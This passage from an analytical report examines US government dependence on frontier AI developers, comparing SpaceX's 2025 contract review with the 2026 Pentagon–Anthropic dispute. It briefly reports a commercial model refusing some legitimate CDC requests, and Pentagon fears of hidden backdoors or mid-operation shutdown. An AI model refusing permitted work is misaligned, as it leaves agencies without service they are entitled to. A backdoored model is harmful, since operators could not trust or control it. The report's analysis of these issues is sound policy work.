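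They can also leave out money that reaches a developer through another company. When the Pentagon pays Palantir for software that runs on another company's model, the contract is with Palantir. Dubach's *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* reports that Palantir's contract for Maven, a system that combines military data for commanders, began at $480 million and grew to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until 2026. Anyone who looked only at Anthropic's own agreement would have missed what was probably the military's most important use of its models.

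### Civilian offers for a dollar

Price is an even worse guide to how much civilian agencies depend on a developer. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other agencies, negotiates government-wide software prices through its OneGov programme. In August 2025, it announced that Anthropic would supply Claude to all three branches of government for $1 (GSA, 2025). Six months later, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude.

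GSA says OneGov's AI agreements have widened access to AI tools for roughly 3.5 million federal employees and saved about $1.4 billion. The savings are presumably the difference between the normal and discounted prices. If so, they reflect the size of the discounts and would be the same however much agencies used the tools.

The early offers are now running out. Under a new agreement, OpenAI charges agencies by use from 1 October 2026 until the end of 2028, at half its usual price per token (the small pieces of text that a model processes). There is no access fee or minimum commitment. The bills should be a much better guide to demand than the trial offers were, since an agency that keeps paying for something it used to get almost free must find it useful. The terms also make it contractually easy to leave, though an agency that has rebuilt its procedures around ChatGPT would have to rebuild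 them again.

### Government versions of commercial models

All four developers offer government-specific models, which are versions of their commercial models that they or their partners have adapted, authorized or hosted for government use. The changes are often more to the hosting and security paperwork than to the model itself. Claude Gov models are adapted more than most. When Anthropic launched them in June 2025, it said they refused less often when handling classified material and better understood intelligence and defence documents.

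The table draws on Constellation Research's *Frontier AI companies land Department of Defense deals*, TBR's *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) and The Intercept's description of the classified agreements. GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's own AI platform for unclassified work.

| Version | What differs from the commercial product | Where it runs | Security level |
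|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Models adapted for national-security customers | Amazon Web Services | Classified; the Pentagon expected to finish moving classified work off Anthropic's models by the end of September 2026 |
| ChatGPT for government, including ChatGPT Mil | A tailored ChatGPT for agencies since January 2025, then a military version | GenAI.mil; Microsoft's Azure cloud for some classified work | Unclassified on GenAI.mil; classified under an agreement of February 2026 |
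| Gemini for Government | Google's commercial AI tools, packaged for agencies | Google's separate public-sector cloud; GenAI.mil | Unclassified on GenAI.mil; later agreement for classified networks |
| Grok for Government | xAI's Grok, sold through a government unit | GenAI.mil; Palantir's Maven | Unclassified on GenAI.mil; later agreement for classified networks |

Agencies often get a developer's models through a cloud company or Palantir. Palantir's FedStart programme, which Anthropic joined in 2025, handles the work of getting other companies' software approved for government use and monitoring it afterwards. This helps a developer enter the market quickly but also makes it easier to replace. If the agency's staff work in Palantir's software and Palantir holds the approvals, the agency can switch to another developer's model without changing everything else.

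It is less clear how far the Pentagon wants to alter the models themselves. Two documents released to The Intercept indicated that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI to minimize refusals of military requests. The Pentagon and OpenAI said these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract contained no such provision.

### Who uses GenAI.mil, and for what

CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) announced GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025, with Gemini for Government as its first model. The platform had 80,000 users at launch (Constantin, 2026, *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*). Within two months it had passed one million users (War Department, *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*), and five of the six military branches had made it their main AI platform (DefenseScoop, *5 out of 6 military branches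 have elevated GenAI.mil*). By the start of July 2026 it had almost 1.7 million users (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, and a few weeks later Graham (2026) reported more than 2 million users in one week, in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. That would be about two-thirds of the roughly three million people who work for the department.

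Counts of GenAI.mil users don't all measure the same thing. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) described the platform as "used by 3 million civilian and military personnel" at about the time the Pentagon was celebrating its first million users, so OpenAI was presumably counting everyone with access. In June, Constantin reported 1.5 million *daily* users, while DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) gave the same number for all users.

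The daily figure is almost certainly wrong. CDAO said later in June that 1.6 million people had entered "tens of millions of prompts" in the first six months. If 1.5 million people had each entered just one prompt a day, the total would have passed 100 million in under ten weeks. Even 99 million prompts would be only about 60 per person, or ten a month. Some people no doubt used the platform constantly, but the average user in that period can't have relied on it very much. Average use may have grown since, particularly after ChatGPT arrived.

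Some government use of AI is also compulsory. One official told Vincent that staff had to run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office, partly to make them learn the skill. Such a rule raises the number of users whether or not it improves the work.

Much of the work done on GenAI.mil is clerical. DefenseScoop describes the platform's purpose as reducing drudgery, and *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes one popular use. If GenAI.mil went down for a week, staff could write those reports themselves, but more slowly.

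Other uses save enough time that going back would be harder. In November 2026 the head of the Pentagon's GenAI task force said that an AI agent (software that carries out a series of steps by itself) had cut one cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* also reports his claim that another agent cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. He leads the team that builds these tools, so he is not a neutral judge, and a tool can save time without being essential. But a unit that plans its staffing around a 15-hour task may not have enough people to do 100 hours of work when the tool fails.

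The Pentagon may already be losing some of its ability to return to working without AI. In April 2026, Jacob Glassman, a senior official in its research and engineering office, said the department had lost "some really, really good people" to a resignation programme, and he presented GenAI.mil as part of the answer to that shortage (DefenseScoop, 2026). In June, the department began moving GAMECHANGER, its search tool for internal policies, onto the platform, starting with Google's Gemini Enterprise (CDAO, 2026). If the people who once did a job have left, or the department has retired the older software, it can't perform that function without the AI service. This kind of dependence counts as indispensability, and the number of users doesn't measure it.

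Some military functions come closer to that point. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays a DefenseScoop interview with the chief data and AI officer of Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world. Engineers on the command's operations floor built about 33 apps in the first two weeks of the war, all inside Maven. One app summarized the previous 24 hours of aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five people hours. About half of the apps are still in use, which suggests the command could do without the rest, though some may have served their purpose. All the figures come from one official with an interest in the project's success, and it is unclear how much the apps depended on any particular developer's model.

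In everyday office work, dependence seems weaker than the headlines imply. A second official told Vincent that work that would take four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official said GenAI.mil offered no way to build agents or connect the models to an email inbox. But CDAO reports that users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, and the department trains sailors to build them. The official may have lacked access to some features, or CDAO may count very simple tools as agents. Either way, many people still use the platform as a chatbot.

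### Dependence on one company or on the group

By September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, was calling the department's earlier reliance on one model a mistake. The department said in June that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models, Fortune (2026) reported, and by September Michael put the figure for classified systems at about 90 per cent. He wants the change to look easy, and moving the work doesn't prove that the replacements do it as well. But Google, OpenAI and xAI now all have agreements that cover classified networks. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* already noted xAI's arrangement when OpenAI announced its own.

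The government has therefore come to depend more on frontier developers as a group but less on each of them. The department would have very little to replace all three with, but if only one withdrew, the other two could probably take over most of its work after some disruption. As a result, the value of the industry's services gives an individual company little protection.

The Pentagon has also built GenAI.mil so that models are easier to swap. In October, Andrew Mapes, CDAO's principal deputy, described the platform as a way to bring AI models to data the department already holds, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI*. If the department controls the data and the website that staff use, a developer supplies only the model.

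Other arrangements have the opposite effect. The contract papers in The Intercept show that OpenAI's amended agreement of 27 February 2026 lets the company place its own engineers with military units, including combatant commands, to help staff use its system. Under the original agreements, all four companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, along with test data for defence uses. In return, they would advise on the Pentagon's AI strategy, forecast risks from future models and take part in simulated crises.

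Engineers who have spent a year with a command will know things about its systems that a rival's engineers don't, which is the kind of investment Williamson had in mind. Security clearances also make it harder for a new supplier to catch up, taking an average of 243 days to process, according to Dubach. The Pentagon could switch fairly quickly among companies that already have cleared staff and approved systems, but bringing in a company that has neither could take most of a year.

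### How much the developers depend on the government

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the document a company must publish before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. Government agency contracts account for less than 1 per cent of the company's annual revenue, according to a Reuters report carried by Mint. The older defence companies get a much larger share of their revenue from government. The figures for them below come from Dubach's blog, and TBR gives the same share for Palantir as Dubach does.

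| Company | Share of revenue from government |
|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% |
| RTX | 55% |
| Palantir | 53.7% in 2025 |
| Boeing | 35.8% in 2024 (defence business) |
| Anthropic | Below 1% |

*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Anthropic had revenue of $4.6 billion in 2025 and $35 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. One per cent of those figures would be $46 million and $350 million. The true government share could be somewhat higher than the prospectus figure, because an agency that reaches Claude through Amazon or Palantir may pay that company instead of Anthropic, and such sales may not count as government agency contracts. ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* reports that 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through cloud providers. Even if the government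 share were several times the stated figure, Anthropic would rely on government far less than Boeing does.

A company in this position can afford to refuse. Anthropic's Pentagon contract was small compared with its revenue, even at the full ceiling. If the public record of $2.0 million obligated is anywhere near complete, the government had promised the company about a hundredth of 1 per cent of what it expected to earn in 2026. Lockheed, by contrast, would lose most of its business without the US government, and it couldn't sell F-35s to the public instead.

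Lockheed's reliance on government money also lets the government exert a good deal of control over the company without owning it. An official who wants Lockheed to change something can use the next order as leverage. The government has almost no such leverage over a frontier developer, so officials who want to overrule one need a stronger tool. In the previous section's model, a developer's low dependence on government revenue raises g, the gain from control. Commercial success may therefore make a developer more attractive to seize or compel, even though it also makes the company more expensive to buy out.

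A small government share does not protect the rest of the business either. Anthropic's prospectus warns that the government's attitude could affect the company's relations with commercial customers and partners. Reuters contrasts this with SpaceX's filing, which focused mainly on the risk of losing government work. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that customers might delay or cancel purchases, or demand extra protection in their contracts, however the litigation with the Pentagon ends. She also lists possible nationalization among the company's political risks.

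A dispute with the government can also threaten Anthropic's other business. Contractors covered by a supply-chain-risk designation might drop Claude entirely rather than run two systems. Nearly half of Anthropic's sales go through Amazon and Google, which are also large government suppliers with a lot to lose from a quarrel. The export order of June 2026 was more direct, cutting off every customer's access to Anthropic's newest models.

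Companies list a wide range of risks in their prospectuses, partly to protect themselves if investors sue, so a warning there doesn't mean the company expects the harm to happen. Anthropic's sales have so far grown through the dispute. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, more than three times the total for 2025, although the president's order and the Pentagon's designation both came in that period. Growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, which thezvi attributes largely to customers' dissatisfaction with some of its models and the strength of its rivals. Sales might have grown faster without the dispute, but the revenue figures do not yet show government hostility driving away large numbers of commercial customers.

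## Did dependence protect SpaceX in 2025?

The best evidence that dependence can protect a company comes from SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite business. In June 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel its government contracts, and officials who reviewed them reportedly decided that most were too important to lose. SpaceX did not yet own an AI developer, but the government probably relied on SpaceX more than it now relies on any one AI company.

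### The contract review

Musk ran a cost-cutting office for Trump until he announced his departure on 28 May. He then attacked the president's tax and spending bill. On 5 June Trump replied that the easiest way to save billions was to "terminate Elon's Governmental Subsidies and Contracts", as The Intercept (2025) reported.

The White House then ordered the Defense Department and NASA to gather details of their dealings with SpaceX, which had about $22 billion in federal contracts. Four people familiar with the order told Reuters it would let the administration move fast if Trump decided to act against Musk. One of them called the review "political ammunition" (*White House reviews SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk feud simmers, sources say*).

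The government's review of SpaceX's contracts came close to measuring how indispensable the company was on each one. On 9 June, an official at the General Services Administration wrote to the agencies, asking them to fill in scorecards giving each contract's value and saying whether a viable competitor could do the work, according to Investing.com's summary of a 19 July Wall Street Journal report (*Trump officials reviewed SpaceX contracts, found most too critical to cut*, 2025). Tangermann's *After Fight With Musk, Trump Reportedly Ordered Review of Government SpaceX Contracts* adds that the review looked at SpaceX's performance and whether competitors would charge less.

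White House and Pentagon officials concluded that most of the contracts were critical to national defence and NASA's missions. A few remained under scrutiny.

All of this rests on unnamed sources, and nobody has published the scorecards. Reuters' sources described the review as preparation for retaliation, while the Journal's described it as a search for waste. The agencies that filled in the scorecards were SpaceX's customers, so they had a reason to call their contracts vital.

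Still, the finding fits what is publicly known. SpaceX flew 11 of the 12 medium and heavy missions in the main national-security launch programme in 2025, and all five American cargo and crew missions to the International Space Station, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX's S-1 lays out its government work and market ambitions* (2026). It was also building a network of hundreds of spy satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, an intelligence agency.

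### The Dragon threat and the calls for seizure

Musk had leverage too, because SpaceX's Dragon was the only American spacecraft then able to take astronauts to the station and back. Soon after Trump's post, he announced that SpaceX would begin decommissioning it. Scientific American's *The Trump-Musk Fight Could Have Huge Consequences for U.S. Space Programs* (2025) explains that NASA would then have had to turn to Russia's Soyuz or Boeing's troubled Starliner. Grush and Pashankar's *Musk Walks Back Threat to Decommission Dragon Spacecraft* (2025) notes that Starliner was not yet certified to carry astronauts. NASA would also have needed a new plan for bringing the station safely out of orbit in 2031, a job it had given to SpaceX.

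Musk withdrew the threat about five hours later. Carrying it out would have risked a NASA contract worth roughly $5 billion. It would also have given the government a much better reason to take control of SpaceX, because Musk would have cut off an essential service over a personal quarrel.

On his podcast that evening, Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, urged Trump to invoke the Defense Production Act and "seize SpaceX tonight, before midnight". The Independent's *Steve Bannon calls for Trump to seize SpaceX now and deport Musk* presents this as a response to the Dragon threat. Bannon repeated the demand the next day in an interview, UnHerd's *Steve Bannon* (2025). He also had personal and political reasons. He had been attacking Musk for months, and he claimed without evidence that Musk was in the country illegally and should be deported.

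Some writers on the left liked the idea of nationalization. The New Republic's *It Would Be So Funny If Trump Nationalized Elon Musk's Companies* cited the $38 billion in contracts, loans, subsidies and tax credits that Musk's businesses had received over the years. A short item in The American Prospect said that nationalizing SpaceX would be better than revoking its contracts. That is a natural conclusion for anyone who thinks the country needs the rockets but shouldn't have to trust their owner, so the dependence that made SpaceX hard to exclude was also an argument for seizing it.

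Bannon held no government office, and according to reports of the review, officials considered cancellation, not seizure. The law he cited also no longer gives presidents the power to seize companies. If Musk had grounded Dragon, a president could more plausibly have used that law to order SpaceX to keep flying.

The Energy Department used the act similarly in March 2026, when it ordered Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to resume pumping in California. The order overrode state regulators who had kept a pipeline shut after a spill in 2015, according to the Roosevelt Institute's *Trump Wields the Defense Production Act to Promote Fossil Fuels* (2026). Because the regulators were the obstacle, the case provides little evidence of how well such an order would work on a company determined to resist it.

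### The search for other suppliers

While some officials were finding that they couldn't drop SpaceX, others were trying to reduce the government's dependence on it. SpaceX had been the favourite to win large parts of Golden Dome, a planned $175 billion missile shield that would rely heavily on satellites. In July 2025 The Japan Times reported that the administration was courting Amazon's Project Kuiper satellite business and several large defence contractors for the programme. Two of its sources said the search had begun before the quarrel, because officials were wary of relying on one company for so much of the system.

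Kuiper had launched 78 of about 3,000 planned satellites, while SpaceX had launched more than 9,000. SpaceX therefore remained the front-runner, though officials thought its share might shrink. SpaceX might not have minded, since Musk had said in April that the company had not bid for Golden Dome work and would rather focus on getting people to Mars.

The Dragon threat made the search more urgent. That week, NASA and Pentagon officials urged Rocket Lab, Stoke Space and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin to develop their rockets and spacecraft faster, according to a Washington Post report relayed by KMJ.

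The Pentagon had already spread its launch contracts among several companies. *SpaceX, ULA, Blue Origin clinch $13.5 billion-dollar Pentagon launch contracts* (Roulette and Taylor) reports that in April 2025 SpaceX, United Launch Alliance and Blue Origin won contracts worth a combined $13.5 billion for roughly 54 missions through 2029. SpaceX's share was $5.9 billion, less than half. But its rivals' newest rockets were just entering service, and SpaceX still flew nearly all the missions that year. A contract with a second company gave the government little protection until that company could fly regularly.

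SpaceX's protection was therefore strongest in the short term. The scorecards showed officials which contracts they couldn't cancel and where they most needed a second supplier.

### Other reasons the contracts survived

Dependence may not have been the only thing that saved the contracts. Musk soon retracted some of his attacks on Trump, and Fox Business' *White House reviewing SpaceX contracts as Trump-Musk spat loses steam* described the quarrel as fading while the review was still under way. If Trump was no longer angry, he had less reason to cancel the contracts. He may also have been bluffing from the start.

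However, the reconciliation was slow and uneven. By the time the Journal published its findings in July, Musk had launched a political party to defeat Republicans who had voted for Trump's bill. SpaceX kept its main contracts through that period too, which makes it more likely that dependence mattered. By May 2026 the two men were on good enough terms for Musk to join a business delegation on Trump's visit to China.

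Price probably mattered too. SpaceX's reusable rockets had made launches much cheaper, so cancelling its contracts to save money might well have cost the government more. Legal obstacles are harder to assess. Reuters found it unclear whether the government could lawfully cancel the contracts, but federal agencies can generally end contracts for their own convenience. SpaceX might have argued in court that a president's anger with its owner was not a proper reason to cancel.

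The case is good evidence that dependence can deter a government from excluding a company, at least for a few months and when no substitute is ready. There is no sign that officials seriously considered seizing SpaceX, so the case is not evidence that dependence deters seizure.

### Rockets and AI models

An AI developer could expect less protection from exclusion than SpaceX had, because its product is easier to replace.

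| | SpaceX's launch and crew services in 2025 | A frontier developer's models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | No other American crew vehicle; rival heavy rockets only just entering service | Several companies with comparable models and agreements for classified networks |
| Physical assets | Rockets, launch sites and thousands of satellites | Data centres, often belonging to cloud companies; the model itself is a set of files |
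| Time to replace | Years of building, testing and certification | Months if a rival already has clearances and approved systems |
| Value after a seizure | Existing designs stay useful for years | The current model falls behind rivals within months |

Replacing a supplier can take a long time in spaceflight. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to build crew vehicles in 2014, and more than a decade later Boeing's was still not ready for regular service. About seven months after deciding to stop using Anthropic's models, the Pentagon said it had moved most of its classified AI work off them. The replacement models may have been somewhat worse, but no launch customer could have switched so quickly.

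SpaceX has flown versions of its Falcon 9 rocket since 2010, and a government that seized the company could keep flying the existing design for years if enough engineers stayed. The satellites would stay in orbit whoever owned them, though the network would need regular replacements. A seized AI model would go out of date much sooner. SpaceX was harder to exclude than an AI developer but probably more useful to seize, so the fact that it kept its contracts is weak evidence about whether an AI developer would keep its independence.

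### What changed when SpaceX bought xAI

In February 2026, SpaceX, which calls itself the government's "primary launch provider", acquired xAI, the frontier developer of the Grok models. The merger protects xAI much better from actions against SpaceX as a whole than from actions against Grok. Seizing SpaceX, or barring all its products, would put launches at risk. But the Pentagon could stop using Grok and still send up its satellites on a Falcon 9 the next day.

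The merger also gave the government more leverage over xAI. US agencies provided about a fifth of the combined company's 2025 revenue, according to SpaceX's preliminary prospectus of June 2026, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*. That is about $3.7 billion of a total of roughly $18.7 billion. Anthropic can afford to lose its government contracts, but refusing the government's demands over Grok would cost SpaceX a lot of money if officials responded by withholding launch orders. Officials could therefore get much of what they wanted without seizing the company.

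One of Musk's companies has already suffered for the conduct of another. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local financial assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations of Brazilian law by X, Musk's social media company. SpaceX did not own X at the time. Brazil eventually took $3.3 million from the two companies, according to Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026). In its prospectus, SpaceX warns that this could happen again, in Brazil or elsewhere, and mentions providing service without charge as a way to spare customers the effects of such a freeze. A government that takes a company's money may therefore not lose the service. Since the merger, X, Grok and the rockets have all belonged to one company, so a dispute over one can more easily affect the others.

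SpaceX's AI business could also compete with the government for rockets, because the company wants to put data centres in orbit. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it may launch its own payloads ahead of additional government contracts, and that this could damage its relationship with regulators and lead to lawsuits. If SpaceX turned down military launches to make room for its own AI satellites, the government would have a strong case for a priority order under the Defense Production Act.

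SpaceX's AI business has also become a large financial burden. In the first quarter of 2026, it accounted for $7.72 billion of the company's $10.1 billion in capital spending and lost $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing*. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reported that Starlink was the only profitable part of the company. If the AI business put the whole company in financial trouble, the government might have to step in to keep the rockets flying, even if it was on good terms with Musk.

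In its prospectus, SpaceX does not treat its importance to the government as a guarantee of good treatment. It warns that agencies can cancel or reduce contracts when they choose. If work begins before the two sides agree on all the terms, the government can set the rest itself, and SpaceX must perform the contract unless it wins an appeal. Close ties with the military might also put off foreign customers. Much of this is routine, but SpaceX's warning that its treatment may depend on which party controls the presidency or Congress closely fits the events of 2025. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027.

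## Why did dependence not spare Anthropic in 2026?

The government excluded Anthropic in February 2026, a day before the US military entered a war in which it used the company's models. The year before, officials had checked which of SpaceX's main contracts they could replace, and SpaceX kept those contracts. With Anthropic, the president announced the decision first, and the Pentagon then took 220 days to stop using the product.

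### From first supplier to excluded supplier

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude through Palantir in November 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's March 2026 order (*anthropic vs dow preliminary injunction ruling*). The Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025. Claude Gov's terms allowed uses that the commercial version's did not, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin's later and fuller ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), notes that after 18 months of vetting, the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance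 while those two prohibitions were in force.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, in talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic dates this demand to September 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. That probably made a quiet compromise harder, because an exception for Anthropic would have broken his own rule.

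Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

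At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out and threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also forbade anyone who does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

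The exclusion therefore came with some compulsion. Hegseth declared that Anthropic "will continue to provide" its services for up to six months, and Trump promised to use the full power of the presidency to make the company comply. If the department had not needed Claude, it could have stopped using it that evening.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March, under both procurement statutes that permit exclusion, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March.

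### What each side wanted

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two prohibitions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it was more worried about gaps in the law. The company argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing statutes don't address, and that Claude might collect more about them than its user intended. A promise to follow the law would not have resolved its concern about those gaps.

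Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* quotes him saying the exceptions cover "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The company told the court that giving up the exceptions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded".

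The Pentagon's main objection was about who decides what the armed forces do. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In his view, the president and the public should make those decisions, within the law, and a supplier should not add its own limits.

Emil Michael set out further reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors, and that its performance might drift as the company added new data. He also wrote that Anthropic had demanded a role in approving operations, used the negotiations for publicity, and questioned the military's use of its technology during active operations.

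The complaint about an approval role had some basis. Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would need to call them in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but it would look much like a veto to a commander who had to phone a software company during an attack. The complaint about the operation was weaker, because Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to what the military had done.

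The lawsuit weakened the government's technical fears. Anthropic submitted evidence that it cannot alter a model or shut it down after delivery, or see what the military asks it, and the government did not rebut this. The usage policy is only a contract term, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing. By August the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and it argued instead that it couldn't trust the company.

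Training still gives a developer some influence after delivery, because a model keeps the refusals it has learned. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had to work with its partners to fix the problem. The Pentagon used Claude Gov, which refuses less, but Anthropic could have trained a later version to refuse more. So the military had much more reason to worry that a model would decline a task, or that it couldn't get a better successor on acceptable terms, than that Anthropic would turn Claude off during a battle.

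The two sides also describe the restrictions differently. In November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin found only the two prohibitions in the final negotiations. A broad reading of "lethal autonomous warfare" might cover some battlefield software, but a Pentagon official has an interest in reading it broadly during a lawsuit.

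### Could Claude be essential and a risk at the same time?

Hegseth's two threats on 24 February look contradictory. An order under the Defense Production Act would have treated Claude as essential to the national defence, while a designation would have treated Anthropic as a danger to it. Lin took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. She also pointed to an email Michael sent Amodei on 4 March, the day after the formal determination, in which he wrote, after reviewing the latest draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

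However, a customer can fear a supplier because it needs the supplier. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said it was undisputed that the model's failure in active operations could have "catastrophic national-security consequences" (WPXI's *Appeals court judges appear to be divided over Pentagon's legal dispute*). That could only be true of a product the military relied on. The Pentagon had a hold-up problem, which explains why officials wanted to either control Anthropic or get rid of it. It also explains Michael's email. Better contract terms would have removed the danger if the terms had been its cause.

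This defence does not work for the accusation of sabotage. Officials who believed Claude might contain a backdoor would not have wanted it in classified systems for another six months, especially during a war. The Pentagon behaved as if it feared a refusal, but one of the two statutes it invoked concerns sabotage by an adversary.

Anthropic's lawyer gave the judges a simpler explanation, that Hegseth had used the designation "to gain leverage in a contract dispute". The email is consistent with that too. Either way, the Pentagon was still trying to get Claude on its own terms after publicly declaring its decision final.

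### How hard was Claude to replace?

Claude was hardest to remove from Palantir's Maven system, which analysts use to find and organize intelligence, including satellite images and drone footage. Several people familiar with Maven told the BBC that it fed this material into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying potential targets. Officials also often used it to prepare one-page briefs for their superiors. Replacing Claude meant making sure another model could interpret the same material well enough, while the military was using the results in the war with Iran.

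Estimates of how long a replacement would take ranged from minutes to 18 months, partly because they covered different tasks. Connecting a piece of software to a different model might take only minutes. An estimate of about three months was for restoring the capability the military would lose. The longest estimate, 12 to 18 months, was for certifying substitutes for use in the same systems.

| Date in 2026 | Days after the order | What people said about the removal |
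|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth allowed six months |
| June | 94–123 | The Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows |
| 27 August | 181 | The six months ran out |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael said about 90 per cent of classified work had moved, including all the work in Maven |
| Week before 5 October | 213–219 | The BBC's sources said the military was still using Claude, including in operations against Iran |
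| 5 October | 220 | The Pentagon said it had ceased using Anthropic's products |
| 20 November | 266 | Michael said it was not using Claude for "war activities" |

The Pentagon's announcement on 5 October came more than five weeks after its own deadline. Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems were "not just plug and play". She attributed the difficulty to how deeply Palantir had built Claude into Maven.

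Michael's account of Maven is hard to reconcile with that. Vincent quotes him in September saying that all the Palantir work had moved "months ago". The BBC's sources described Claude's role in Maven and its continued use in operations, but the BBC did not say outright that the remaining use went through Maven. Both accounts could be true if the remaining users reached Claude some other way. If they did not, the accounts conflict. Michael has a reason to make the change look easy, and several of the BBC's sources were contractors who work with these systems and spoke anonymously.

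None of the forecasts fit the whole job well. The estimate in minutes was clearly wrong for Maven. The three-month estimate looks optimistic but not absurd, given how much work the Pentagon said it had moved by June. The longest estimate was too long for companies already partway through the approval process, but it may still be about right for a newcomer, since Anthropic's clearance alone took 18 months.

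The 220 days may overstate or understate the Pentagon's dependence on Claude. The Pentagon had permission to keep using Claude for six months, so some offices had little reason to hurry, and a faster switch may have been technically possible. But removing a model is easier than matching its performance. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. A former senior defence official, however, told the BBC that people had been concerned about moving to OpenAI and other tools when the order came. Both accounts report impressions rather than test results, and they may describe different months.

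Anthropic cannot patch a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so every new version is a complete replacement that the Pentagon and the cloud companies test before approving. They already had a procedure for replacing one model with another. Adapting the software, instructions and habits that people had built around Claude presumably took longer.

The agreements that brought xAI, OpenAI and Google onto classified networks gave the Pentagon alternatives to Anthropic. As Hegseth said in February, other vendors were willing to accept his terms. But the department had relied on one model until then, so those vendors did not yet have working replacements in place.

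Civilian agencies moved much faster than the Pentagon. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its shared AI service. Claude was no longer available at the Treasury by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", so it was still finding out what it would lose after the president had decided. These agencies could act quickly because most of them were losing a convenient tool, whereas the Pentagon could not do so without disrupting a war.

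### Mythos, a product the government still wanted

The government seems to have treated Anthropic differently over Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after Trump had told agencies to stop using its technology. The company had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. On 17 April, Amodei met senior White House officials to discuss working together on the model.

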